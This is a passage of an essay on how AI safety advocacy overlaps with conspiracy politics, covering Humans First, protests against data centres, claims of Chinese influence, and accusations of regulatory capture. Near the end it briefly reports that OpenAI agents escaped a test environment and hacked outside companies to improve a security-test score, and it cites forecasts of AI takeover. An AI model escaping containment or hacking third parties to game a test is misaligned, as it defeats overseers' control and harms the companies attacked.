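The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the research and advocacy group that organised that statement, also helped to create Humans First, the best example of an overlap between AI safety advocacy and conspiracy politics. In January 2026 two CAIS staff, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First, a campaign group meant to build a popular movement on AI. One of the group's organisers said that CAIS had "incubated" it and given it a loan, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

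Most of the detailed history comes from Transformer, a publication about AI. It discloses that its main funder, the charity Coefficient Giving, has also given CAIS more than $10 million. Transformer traces the idea to Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered AI for *War Room*, the podcast of Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Allen's main target is *transhumanism*, the belief that technology can free people from the limits of the human condition. He thinks many AI industry leaders hold this belief and that it should trouble Christians in particular. His view is not in itself a conspiracy theory, since some technologists openly advocate transhumanism.

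Allen did not share the fear that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to start a social movement. In 2025 he met Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run CAIS, and they began discussing a new group that summer. They had a political reason to want conservatives in it. In a poll that Humans First cites, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted rules for AI. But investors who opposed such rules had influence with the president, and Republican politicians were reluctant to oppose them.

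Humans First opened to the public in March as a nonpartisan organisation with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left wing. According to Spitfire News, the group soon held nine town halls in one month, starting in Florida, and Allen promoted them on Bannon's podcast. NBC News reports that about 75 people came to a church in Manhattan to hear why politicians should refuse money from AI companies.

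### Amy Kremer's record

The leader of the right wing was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that emerged in 2009. She was one of the first to promote the false theory that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. After the 2020 election she prominently denied Trump's defeat. She helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but did not take part in the attack.

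Staff at CAIS had asked Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organiser, who might lead the conservative side, and he recommended Kremer. He told Transformer that he valued her ability to inspire people to act and to communicate a message. The AI safety organisation was looking for a conservative organiser, and the one it found had promoted conspiracy theories. In the case of fluoridation, the John Birch Society took up the issue itself, without a request from dentists.

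A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of conservatives campaigning for an "America First AI policy", with Kremer in charge. She said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that a joint organisation had been a good idea in theory, but that left and right used different language and worked in different ways. According to Transformer, hostile claims about who was really behind the group also played a significant part in the split. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left because of the split. McCoy worked on turning the group's left wing into a separate organisation, then quit too.

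The new Humans First hired several veterans of Trump's campaigns. Its Texas director, Cathy Latham, had signed a document falsely certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020. When Transformer published its account, the group had not repaid its loan from CAIS, and Kremer would not say how large the loan was.

When Transformer asked about conspiracy theories, the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, accused journalists of using the phrase to "gaslight people". He described the record in question as asking about the origins of Covid-19 and voting irregularities in 2020. He also said that even Anthony Fauci's biggest admirers now accepted that a lab leak was likely.

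Barron had a point about the unfair labelling of the lab-leak hypothesis, though he overstated how widely experts accept it. But this example does not excuse the rest of Kremer's record. Courts and recounts found no fraud that could have changed the result of the 2020 election, and Barron's statement did not mention Obama's birthplace.

### What Humans First asks for

The group's proposals contain much less conspiracy theory than its leader's past would suggest. In May 2026 it organised a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the letter warned that powerful AI could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. It called for mandatory testing and government approval before companies release such systems. The letter complained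 about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, but none of its proposals depends on belief in a secret plot, and many AI safety researchers would support them.

Kremer's own language is more conspiratorial. In the press release announcing the group's new identity, she said the billionaires who wanted a free hand to develop AI were the same ones who had banned Trump from their platforms and silenced anyone who questioned the official account of Covid-19. This is partly true, since Facebook suspended Trump and removed posts claiming the virus was man-made. But Kremer was also giving an audience that already distrusted these companies a new target, much as earlier movements did with fluoride and 5G.

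Kremer also told Transformer that technology companies had "bought off everybody in Washington DC". AI investors and executives do spend heavily on politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. But Kremer considerably exaggerated a real lobbying campaign by describing it as the bribery of an entire city. Whether her claim amounts to a conspiracy theory depends on how literally she meant it.

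In September Kremer led a bus tour called the "AI Data Center Revolt" through states with close midterm races. Its message was that residents were subsidising wealthy corporations without having a say, according to Parks (2026), in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt' against AI data center expansion*. Kremer was already a political insider. She represents Georgia on the Republican National Committee, according to Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*.

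The group published a policy platform in October that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Some AI safety advocates also want export controls on advanced chips. The visa restrictions come more from the immigration politics of Trump's movement, so the group's new allies may be influencing its agenda as well as its rhetoric.

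### A protester who had not heard of Kremer

On 18 July Humans First coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). Many were small, with about a dozen people each in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in California's Imperial County. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, lives beside the county with the world's highest concentration of data centres, but there was no protest near his home. He drove nearly an hour to one in West Virginia and concluded that Humans First was "at best" off to a slow start (Steidler, in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*).

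Many protesters did not think of themselves as part of Kremer's movement. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people protested against a data centre planned by CoreWeave. Renee Spaziani, one of the organisers, told Transformer she had learned only that day, from a journalist, that Kremer had helped organise the 6 January rally. The other protesters interviewed seemed to know little about Humans First beyond its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties.

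Spaziani had already received emails from progressives who opposed the data centre but worried about joining a protest linked to a conservative group. They feared that the group also stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. This is a small example of how association can make people hesitate to join a coalition even when they share its goal. But their worry was about the group's politics, not conspiracy theories, and we don't know how many stayed away.

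Elsewhere, the protests drew people from the left. Ivan DelSol, whom Reuters describes as left-leaning, helped lead the protest in Imperial County. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Barron defended the anti-Trump signs at the group's events by saying that Trump's own movement had grown by winning people over.

### Water, secrecy and stranger claims

Opponents of data centres mostly give ordinary reasons. A website for the July protests listed secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise (Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026)). According to the Miami Herald, farmers Bart and Amy Snyder of Wolcott, Indiana, learned that a company would build a data centre 300 yards from their home. They feared it would drain the local aquifers, so they began a campaign to unseat three county officials who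 had supported it.

People can check each of these complaints, and the answers differ from place to place. The data centre project in Imperial County could use 260 million gallons of water a year from the Colorado River. That is about 0.03% of the roughly one trillion gallons a year that the local irrigation district has rights to take from the river, mostly for farming. A much smaller withdrawal could matter more to a farm that depends on a nearby well.

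The complaint about secrecy is often justified. Developers have frequently asked local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, and residents have sometimes learned who was behind a project only after it was well advanced. As with the AEC's unpublished accident study, this secrecy encourages people to imagine what else might be hidden.

Stein and colleagues mention a conspiracy claim that powerful people plan to replace certain individuals with intelligent machines. In January 2025 the software billionaire Larry Ellison stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a huge data-centre project, and said that AI could help design mRNA vaccines against cancer. Some opponents of vaccines took this as evidence that the project was a scheme to inject the public. Like the story about Bill Gates and microchips, this theory grew out of a real remark by a billionaire.

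The John Birch Society's magazine, The New American, has taken up data centres too. This matters less than the society's campaign against fluoridation did, because many other organisations also object to data centres.

Ordinary opponents sometimes borrow the language of conspiracy theorists. Spaziani suggested that if the "high elites" wanted a data centre, they should build it on the island once owned by the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. She was joking about the rich, not alleging a plot, but an unsympathetic reporter could easily make her sound like a conspiracy theorist. Researchers have estimated how much of the discussion of geoengineering is conspiratorial, but nobody seems to have done so for AI or data centres, so these examples show only that the fringe exists.

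### How far has absorption gone?

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results probably overstate opposition nationwide, because the communities that held votes were likely to have unusually strong opposition already. Like the results of the fluoridation referendums, they are hard to attribute to a conspiracy movement, and opponents had simpler reasons, such as electricity bills. Kremer had also told Reuters that she did not support moratoriums on data centres, so any town that voted for one went further than she wanted.

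People who have promoted conspiracy theories have clearly taken up concern about AI. Humans First campaigns mainly for testing, regulation and local consent, so it does not quite fit the definition of a conspiracy movement. But its leader became known partly through conspiracy theories, and she could bring them into the group's campaigns.

Absorption also requires outsiders to see the concern as belonging to the movement, and there is little sign that they do. The Miami Herald describes a coalition of parents, religious leaders, environmentalists and former Tea Party activists that ranges from Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Conservative outlets have disowned Humans First, and a source told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. A group that has trouble speaking for conservatives is unlikely to become the public face of a concern that most Americans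 share.

This could change if reporters keep asking local organisers about 6 January, as they did in Kenilworth. Pollsters could track any change by asking people which groups they associate with warnings about AI. They would need to ask about data centres and loss of control separately, because the two concerns have different advocates. Humans First was started by people who feared the most advanced AI, but its summer protests were about data centres. Researchers and the heads of AI companies are still the best-known people warning that humans could lose control of AI, and the website for the July protests did not list that danger.

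## How are AI's critics themselves accused of conspiracy?

Some investors and politicians believe AI's critics are part of a secret plot. They say China is behind the opposition to data centres, or that AI safety advocacy is a front for rich donors, for the left, or for AI companies that want to shut out rivals. These stories contain some truth, but the people telling them have often claimed far more than they could show.

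### The "two cells" in Utah

In early May 2026, local officials in Utah approved Stratos, a planned 40,000-acre data centre project, and hundreds of people protested. Its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, a star of the television programme *Shark Tank*, told Fox News on 11 May that his team had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy, and he named several people connected with them. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) recounts that he called his evidence "irrefutable". According to Fortune (2026), he also claimed, without evidence, that more than 90% of the protesters had been paid and bussed in. Reporting by the Salt Lake Tribune disputes this.

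For Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), NPR reporters checked the non-profit's tax records and found that its 2024 revenue was about $200,000, similar to other years in the past decade. Those records predate the protests, so they can't rule out a later payment, but it was up to O'Leary to show that there had been one.

O'Leary said on 25 June, after the groups sent him a legal demand, that he had no evidence tying them to China. Fox News apologised the next day. A state senator who had shared the accusation wrote, "I was duped." KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* reports that the two groups and two of the people he named are suing O'Leary and Fox for defamation, and that Elevate says it has lost clients. Both defendants say they will fight the case. O'Leary had meanwhile agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after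 the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

O'Leary's accusation was a conspiracy theory by Douglas and Sutton's definition, and it would have been one even if he had been right.

Others made vaguer claims. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said in May that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money", meaning political spending from hidden donors. The fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem as if the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. In June, Republicans on a House committee said there was "strong evidence" that campaigns linked to China were partly fuelling the opposition (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). But the committee's chairman was also asking the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on whether the government had seen any such evidence.

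### Amplifying a protest and creating one

There is good evidence that foreign states have amplified opposition to data centres by spreading protesters' messages further. They created the opposition only if it would not exist without them, and there is very little evidence of that.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The users were probably staff of a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They posed as Americans on X and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, in comments and cartoons posted with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. "The debate existed already," Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, told reporters. OpenAI depends on data centres and would benefit if people blamed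 China for opposition to them, which makes its modest conclusion more believable.

In August, X said that about 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts it had identified, or one in a thousand, were posting about AI and energy in a way that could manipulate the debate. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) goes well beyond this finding, although the article calls the domestic opposition "very real".

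The most cited evidence comes from Alethea, a company that sells intelligence about online threats. Its *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counted roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, or about four a day across the three countries. Alethea says that foreign states "did not create this grievance". It also describes a Russian operation that invented news stories, including one predicting a major earthquake, but the stories targeted a data centre in Armenia.

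Much of the other material repeats true reporting by Americans. Richards found, for example, that apparently pro-Russian accounts had reposted thermal footage of data centres first broadcast by PBS. Alethea told him that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", but it also warned that foreign activity could lead to stalled permits and "radicalized opposition".

Some foreign activity may have no government behind it. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) mentions a Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, with 44,000 followers. 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages, which it treats as spam, posting AI-generated pictures of farmland with the message that data centres should not be allowed to spoil it. Spammers look for subjects that already attract attention, so these pages are better evidence that Americans dislike data centres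 than that a foreign state caused that dislike.

The strongest evidence of a financial link concerns a few small left-wing groups. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds American fringe groups that have begun campaigning against data centres and have helped to block one or two. In November the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, reported that a chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation had helped residents near Atlanta stop a $1.6 billion project. Catenacci (2026), in *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind 'Citizens' Who Blocked $1.6B 'Racist' Data Center*, says Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman, backs the party. In 2023 Singham denied taking instructions from any government or political party.

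This is a legitimate subject for reporters. But the headline puts "citizens" in quotation marks, as if the residents were not really citizens with complaints of their own. They had objected to pollution, noise and higher energy bills. Help from a socialist party does not show that those complaints came from China.

The best reason for suspicion is how fast opinion changed. Masley cites polls by Heatmap, a news site about energy and climate, in which registered voters were evenly divided in August 2025 about having a data centre nearby. By May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% were in favour. A foreign campaign could cause such a swing, but it would have to reach far more people than the campaigns OpenAI and X found. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence online, told NPR that "we haven't found much". He could not rule out quiet payments to influencers, but he saw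 no need for them because the complaints came from real people who meant what they said.

Andy Lee Roth of Project Censored, a media watchdog, worries that stories about foreign influence will be used to dismiss AI's critics in general, and that some critics will keep quiet for fear of looking like foreign agents. The Utah case supports the first worry, since O'Leary responded to local objections by accusing the objectors.

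Critics of the industry can overreach in the same way. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant, told Axios that the story of a Chinese plot was the new message Big Tech wanted to use. NPR reported that many of the people repeating the story have money in AI. But investors with the same interests can easily come to believe the same story without coordinating.

### A front for effective altruists?

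*Effective altruism* is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, often by calculation. Many of its members came to believe that AI could cause human extinction, and they provided much of the early money and staff for AI safety research. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* acknowledges that the two communities still share donors and conferences, and that outsiders find it hard to tell them apart.

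The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article hostile to the movement, uses these ties to argue that Humans First is a fake grassroots group. CAIS, whose staff set up the group, has received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving, the charity of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Dossier says the group's website did not name its founders. If so, the charge of *astroturfing*, or passing off an organisation's campaign as a spontaneous popular one, was partly fair when the group began.

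The Dossier offers much less support for its next conclusion, that Humans First is a "censorship vehicle" for the left. It argues that AI safety campaigners would use rules against harmful AI output to suppress conservative opinions, but quotes no proposal from the group that would do so. The group's letter to Trump was about dangers such as biological weapons.

The article also weakens its own case by accepting that Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who both signed a declaration on AI organised with help from people in the movement, may have come to their doubts independently. According to the article, the organisers "didn't build these views" but "harvested them", which is the same distinction as between amplifying a protest and creating it.

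Others blame the left, as Curtis (2026) does in the headline *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. Effective altruists (EAs) would be odd agents for the American left, however. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

Some of the most pointed criticism has come from AI safety researchers. In a survey of 17 experts two years before Transformer's article, Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said outsiders could not easily tell how far to trust the field's stated motives, because acting on them often looked the same as seeking power. Daniel Filan compared the AI companies to oil companies "founded by people super concerned about climate change". Both saw why the field might look suspicious without supposing a secret plan.

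The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called efforts to publicise AI's risks "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, so "dark" describes those grants poorly. The industry's side is also well funded. Leading the Future, the political committee that Andreessen's firm supports, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million.

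### "Regulatory capture"

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of *regulatory capture*. This happens when an industry gets regulators or lawmakers to serve its interests instead of the public's. Sacks said Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

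Sacks repeated the charge after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for new laws on 30 November 2026. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside AI companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks objected that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

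He is right that complying with the rules would cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is a tenth of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and a thousandth for one that takes in $5 billion. Lawmakers could avoid much of this disparity by exempting small companies and models, which would also best answer the charge of capture. But VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. With the exemption, the rules would not cover some of the systems that worry advocates.

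Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the AI companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Large companies can also absorb the costs of liability more easily, and liability is a weak deterrent to a disaster so large that nobody could pay for it. Fortune (2026) instead replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

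The prediction that such rules would favour large companies is not a conspiracy theory, because Amodei published his plan and people can judge its likely effects by reading it. The claim that Anthropic spreads fears it does not hold in order to win those rules does allege a secret plan. That claim would need evidence of what the company's leaders privately believe, such as internal emails like those that exposed Monsanto's ghostwriting, and not just evidence that Anthropic would benefit.

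Some evidence suggests that the fear is genuine. Amodei says Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which could put it behind in a race with competitors. Axios reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their most powerful unreleased models can no longer be released safely. But Anthropic has raised and spent billions of dollars to build the technology it warns about, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether that was hypocritical. It asked the same about Sacks, who accused Anthropic of self-interest although he himself came from technology investing.

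People can also be sincere and still propose rules that benefit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applies to everyone could help the leader stay ahead. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still did not want him to decide how the industry should be governed.

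### When does following the money go too far?

Asking who pays for a campaign is ordinary scrutiny, and sometimes it uncovers a real secret, as it did with Merck's payments in Texas. But a payment alone doesn't show that the donor directed the campaign, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Showing that the campaign has a hidden purpose takes further evidence, and none of this settles whether its claims are true.

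By this standard, reporters were right to ask who founded Humans First and who funds the Party for Socialism and Liberation. The Dossier went too far when it inferred a censorship plot from grants, and O'Leary had not even found a payment. The industry's critics can likewise fairly say that AI investors are paying to influence elections, but that does not show that everyone who opposes AI regulation works for those investors.

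### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Within 48 hours police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected with him, for shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

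The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Posting on a public server does not show that he worked with the group or that anyone there knew what he was planning. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence".

The connection between his ideas and those of AI safety advocates is harder to dismiss. He seems to have feared what many of them fear, and Transformer concedes that a person who expects AI to kill everyone might see arson as the lesser evil. Some advocates have also used reckless language. CAIS parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after clips emerged in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted his words and had meant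 that the public would want to shut AI down.

Opponents can use the attack to argue that warnings about extinction incite violence. Transformer quotes no opponent who did so, but it replies that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is imperfect, because few climate scientists predict that everyone will die soon. A single attack can't show how much the warnings contributed, and it has no bearing on whether they are true.

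The people who celebrated the attack online also did not seem to come from AI safety groups. Transformer found that people familiar with AI were quick to condemn the attack, while jokes and offers of bail money came from outsiders on Reddit and Instagram. A few comments are a poor guide to public opinion, but they suggest that some of the sympathy for the attacker came from anger at rich executives, which was common long before most people had heard warnings that AI might kill them.

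## What should AI safety advocates do about conspiratorial allies?

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to work with people who promote conspiracy theories. The disputes over fluoride, reactors and GM crops can guide them only as far as AI resembles those technologies, and AI differs in that many of the people warning about it are also building it.

### Warnings from inside the industry

In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the American military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk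 next year at about 10%*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent AI under control (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

In July, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day. A day later there were more than 1,200, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted these tools ready for later and did not call for an immediate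 slowdown.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded favourably, having already said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test.

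Insiders also raised concerns in the older disputes. Gofman and Tamplin worked at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, and William Marcus worked for the EPA, but the institutions they criticised punished them. Virologists stopped some bird flu research for about a year, which is the closest precedent for what AI companies are now discussing. The head of Monsanto never asked governments to slow down GM crops. With so many well-known insiders warning about AI, a conspiracy movement would find it hard to become the group the public most associates with that concern.

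### Profits and forecasts

The same support from industry makes people suspicious. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) lists Anthropic alongside OpenAI among the donors trying to buy political influence. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals for new laws were poorly received outside his company. Amodei expected some of this, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture when it talks about risk.

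A warning can be true even when a company profits from it. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support an international treaty limiting CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, after realising it could sell substitutes. But in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, learning of a scientist's financial interest lowered people's opinion of a claim about as much as learning of a flaw in the study. Advocates who rely on AI executives as witnesses can expect some of that distrust.

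A bigger difference is that the warning about an AI takeover is a forecast. Researchers can measure children's exposure to fluoride and test their IQ, but they can't observe a takeover in advance. Even a year without one would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Someone who put that year's risk at 10% would have given a 90% chance of no takeover, and someone who put it at 0.1% would have given 99.9%, so the result favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.1.

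Success could also make the warning look foolish. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. If he is right and governments respond well, the public may remember the warning as a false alarm.

Some relevant evidence exists, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents, but judging what such an incident implies about more powerful systems takes expertise that most people lack. They will have to decide whom to trust, so advocates' choice of allies probably matters more for AI than it did for fluoride.

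### Keeping a distance

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that advocates should not try to build a popular movement at all. He thinks few people know the case for AI safety, so the public would judge the whole field by its most visible protesters. In his view, mass campaigns also require uncomfortable alliances, and opponents could then blame respectable researchers for any of the movement's blunders, especially if the same donors funded both the campaigns and the research.

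He accepts that radicals sometimes help moderates, but thinks this happens only if the public clearly distinguishes the two. The experiments on radical flanks are consistent with this, since participants learned exactly who the moderates were.

Leicht also worries that a movement couldn't change its demands as easily as experts, who keep changing their minds about which policies would reduce the risk. A movement built around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by the time he wrote. He expects broader anger at technology companies would gradually take over the movement.

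Leicht's best evidence is a vote in 2025, when 99 senators rejected a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Steve Bannon had helped to rally conservatives against the proposal, and politicians believed the opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had organised that opposition, he argues, lobbyists could have dismissed it as astroturf. Humans First had a similar problem a few months later, when hostile claims about who was behind the group helped to split it.

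The vote also complicates Leicht's case. He says himself that Bannon, who has promoted false claims about the 2020 election, did far more to defeat the proposal than the campaign group PauseAI did. Advocates benefited from Bannon's opposition without having to recruit him or appear with him, which suggests that conspiratorial allies may be most useful when they act independently.

Keeping their distance from conspiracy theorists gives advocates only limited protection, however. Geoengineering Monitor disowns chemtrail believers, but they cite it anyway, and the American Dental Association's dossier listed reputable critics of fluoride alongside the Ku Klux Klan. Advocates who avoid public campaigning also leave campaigning to others, as the dentists who refused to debate fluoridation did.

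### Building a movement before others do

Transformer argues that this has already happened with AI. It says advocates spent years talking privately to executives and officials, and lobbyists, populists and radicalised individuals filled the gap. Alexander McCoy, who then led the left wing of Humans First, said Congress would legislate on AI one way or another and would listen to whichever organised groups turned up. He warned that if advocates stay out of politics, the AI safety community's concerns "will be left out".

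The public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so advocates may need allies who care more about jobs, children or data centres. The advocates' own protests are small; a march past AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI's American branch, says the group welcomes people with all sorts of reasons for concern, provided they agree with its proposals. This rule would exclude someone with different demands but not a conspiracy theorist who wants a pause. De Simone also wants to keep the group bipartisan, because he has seen climate change become a partisan issue in the United States.

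Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, think a movement could put useful pressure on companies and politicians. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), the organisation names a widely shared grievance as one of five ingredients of a successful movement, but says grievances about AI remain fragmented. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote its report on AI, told Transformer that climate campaigners disagree about much but all want to limit warming. Striking screenwriters, people living near data centres and researchers who fear superintelligence have no such common goal.

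Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that an alliance with the wider opposition to AI would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the problem. He says the two sides already disagree about data centres' water use. The protests that Humans First coordinated in July give his view some support, since their website listed water but not loss of control.

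Kahan's comparison of two vaccines suggests that it helps to be the first to explain a technology, but it is probably too late to do that with AI.

A larger movement would also include people its leaders can't control. Rogers says that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular but greatly raised the profile of home insulation, and that more moderate groups then made progress. Violence is different, because opponents may hold the whole community responsible for it. After a petrol bomb was thrown at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

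### Finding messengers whom suspicious people trust

Brendan Steinhauser recommended Amy Kremer to the founders of Humans First because she could move people whom AI researchers could not. His own appeal to conservatives is more conventional. *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (Steinhauser, 2025) draws on the threat of foreign attacks on power and water systems and on fears about jobs, without alleging a secret plot.

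Some evidence supports choosing messengers carefully. Marks and colleagues found that people preferred advice from those who shared their politics, even when the task was sorting shapes. O'Brien and colleagues found that citing scientists made almost no difference to readers with little trust in science. Those readers were judging a false story about a virus, but if the pattern holds for true claims, a letter from a thousand AI researchers may not persuade such readers either.

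Kremer's record made it easy for opponents to insult her. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the industry's political committee, told Transformer that no one was better than Kremer at "storming buildings and rallying people to extreme causes". She did not take part in the attack on the Capitol. No one has published evidence on whether she has persuaded conservatives who would otherwise have ignored AI.

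Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, has tried working with elected politicians instead. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who want rules for AI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the project began with more than $7 million of advertising and would also pay for polls of conservative opinion. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* lists Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton among the first four beneficiaries. *The Washington Post* wrongly called Cotton's question about the Wuhan laboratory debunked, which may help him with people who distrust the press.

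This approach doesn't avoid awkward records altogether, since Hawley voted in January 2021 against accepting some states' presidential results. But low-trust communities contain many people who have never campaigned on a false conspiracy claim. A pastor, a farmer or a retired soldier might be trusted as much as Kremer without giving opponents the same material to use against the cause.

### Agreeing on one demand

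Advocates could also cooperate with almost anyone, but only on a specific request. The letter to Trump in May 2026, for example, asked for mandatory safety testing. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Kremer and Bannon as signatories alongside Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. Van Beek endorsed the testing but none of Kremer's other beliefs. Researchers could not by themselves have set loyal Trump supporters against the White House's preference for light regulation, as Axios reported the letter did.

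Leicht also prefers narrow groups, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He argues that if such a group blunders, the damage is less likely to spread to AI safety researchers, because outsiders don't associate the group mainly with them. But a campaign on child safety may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

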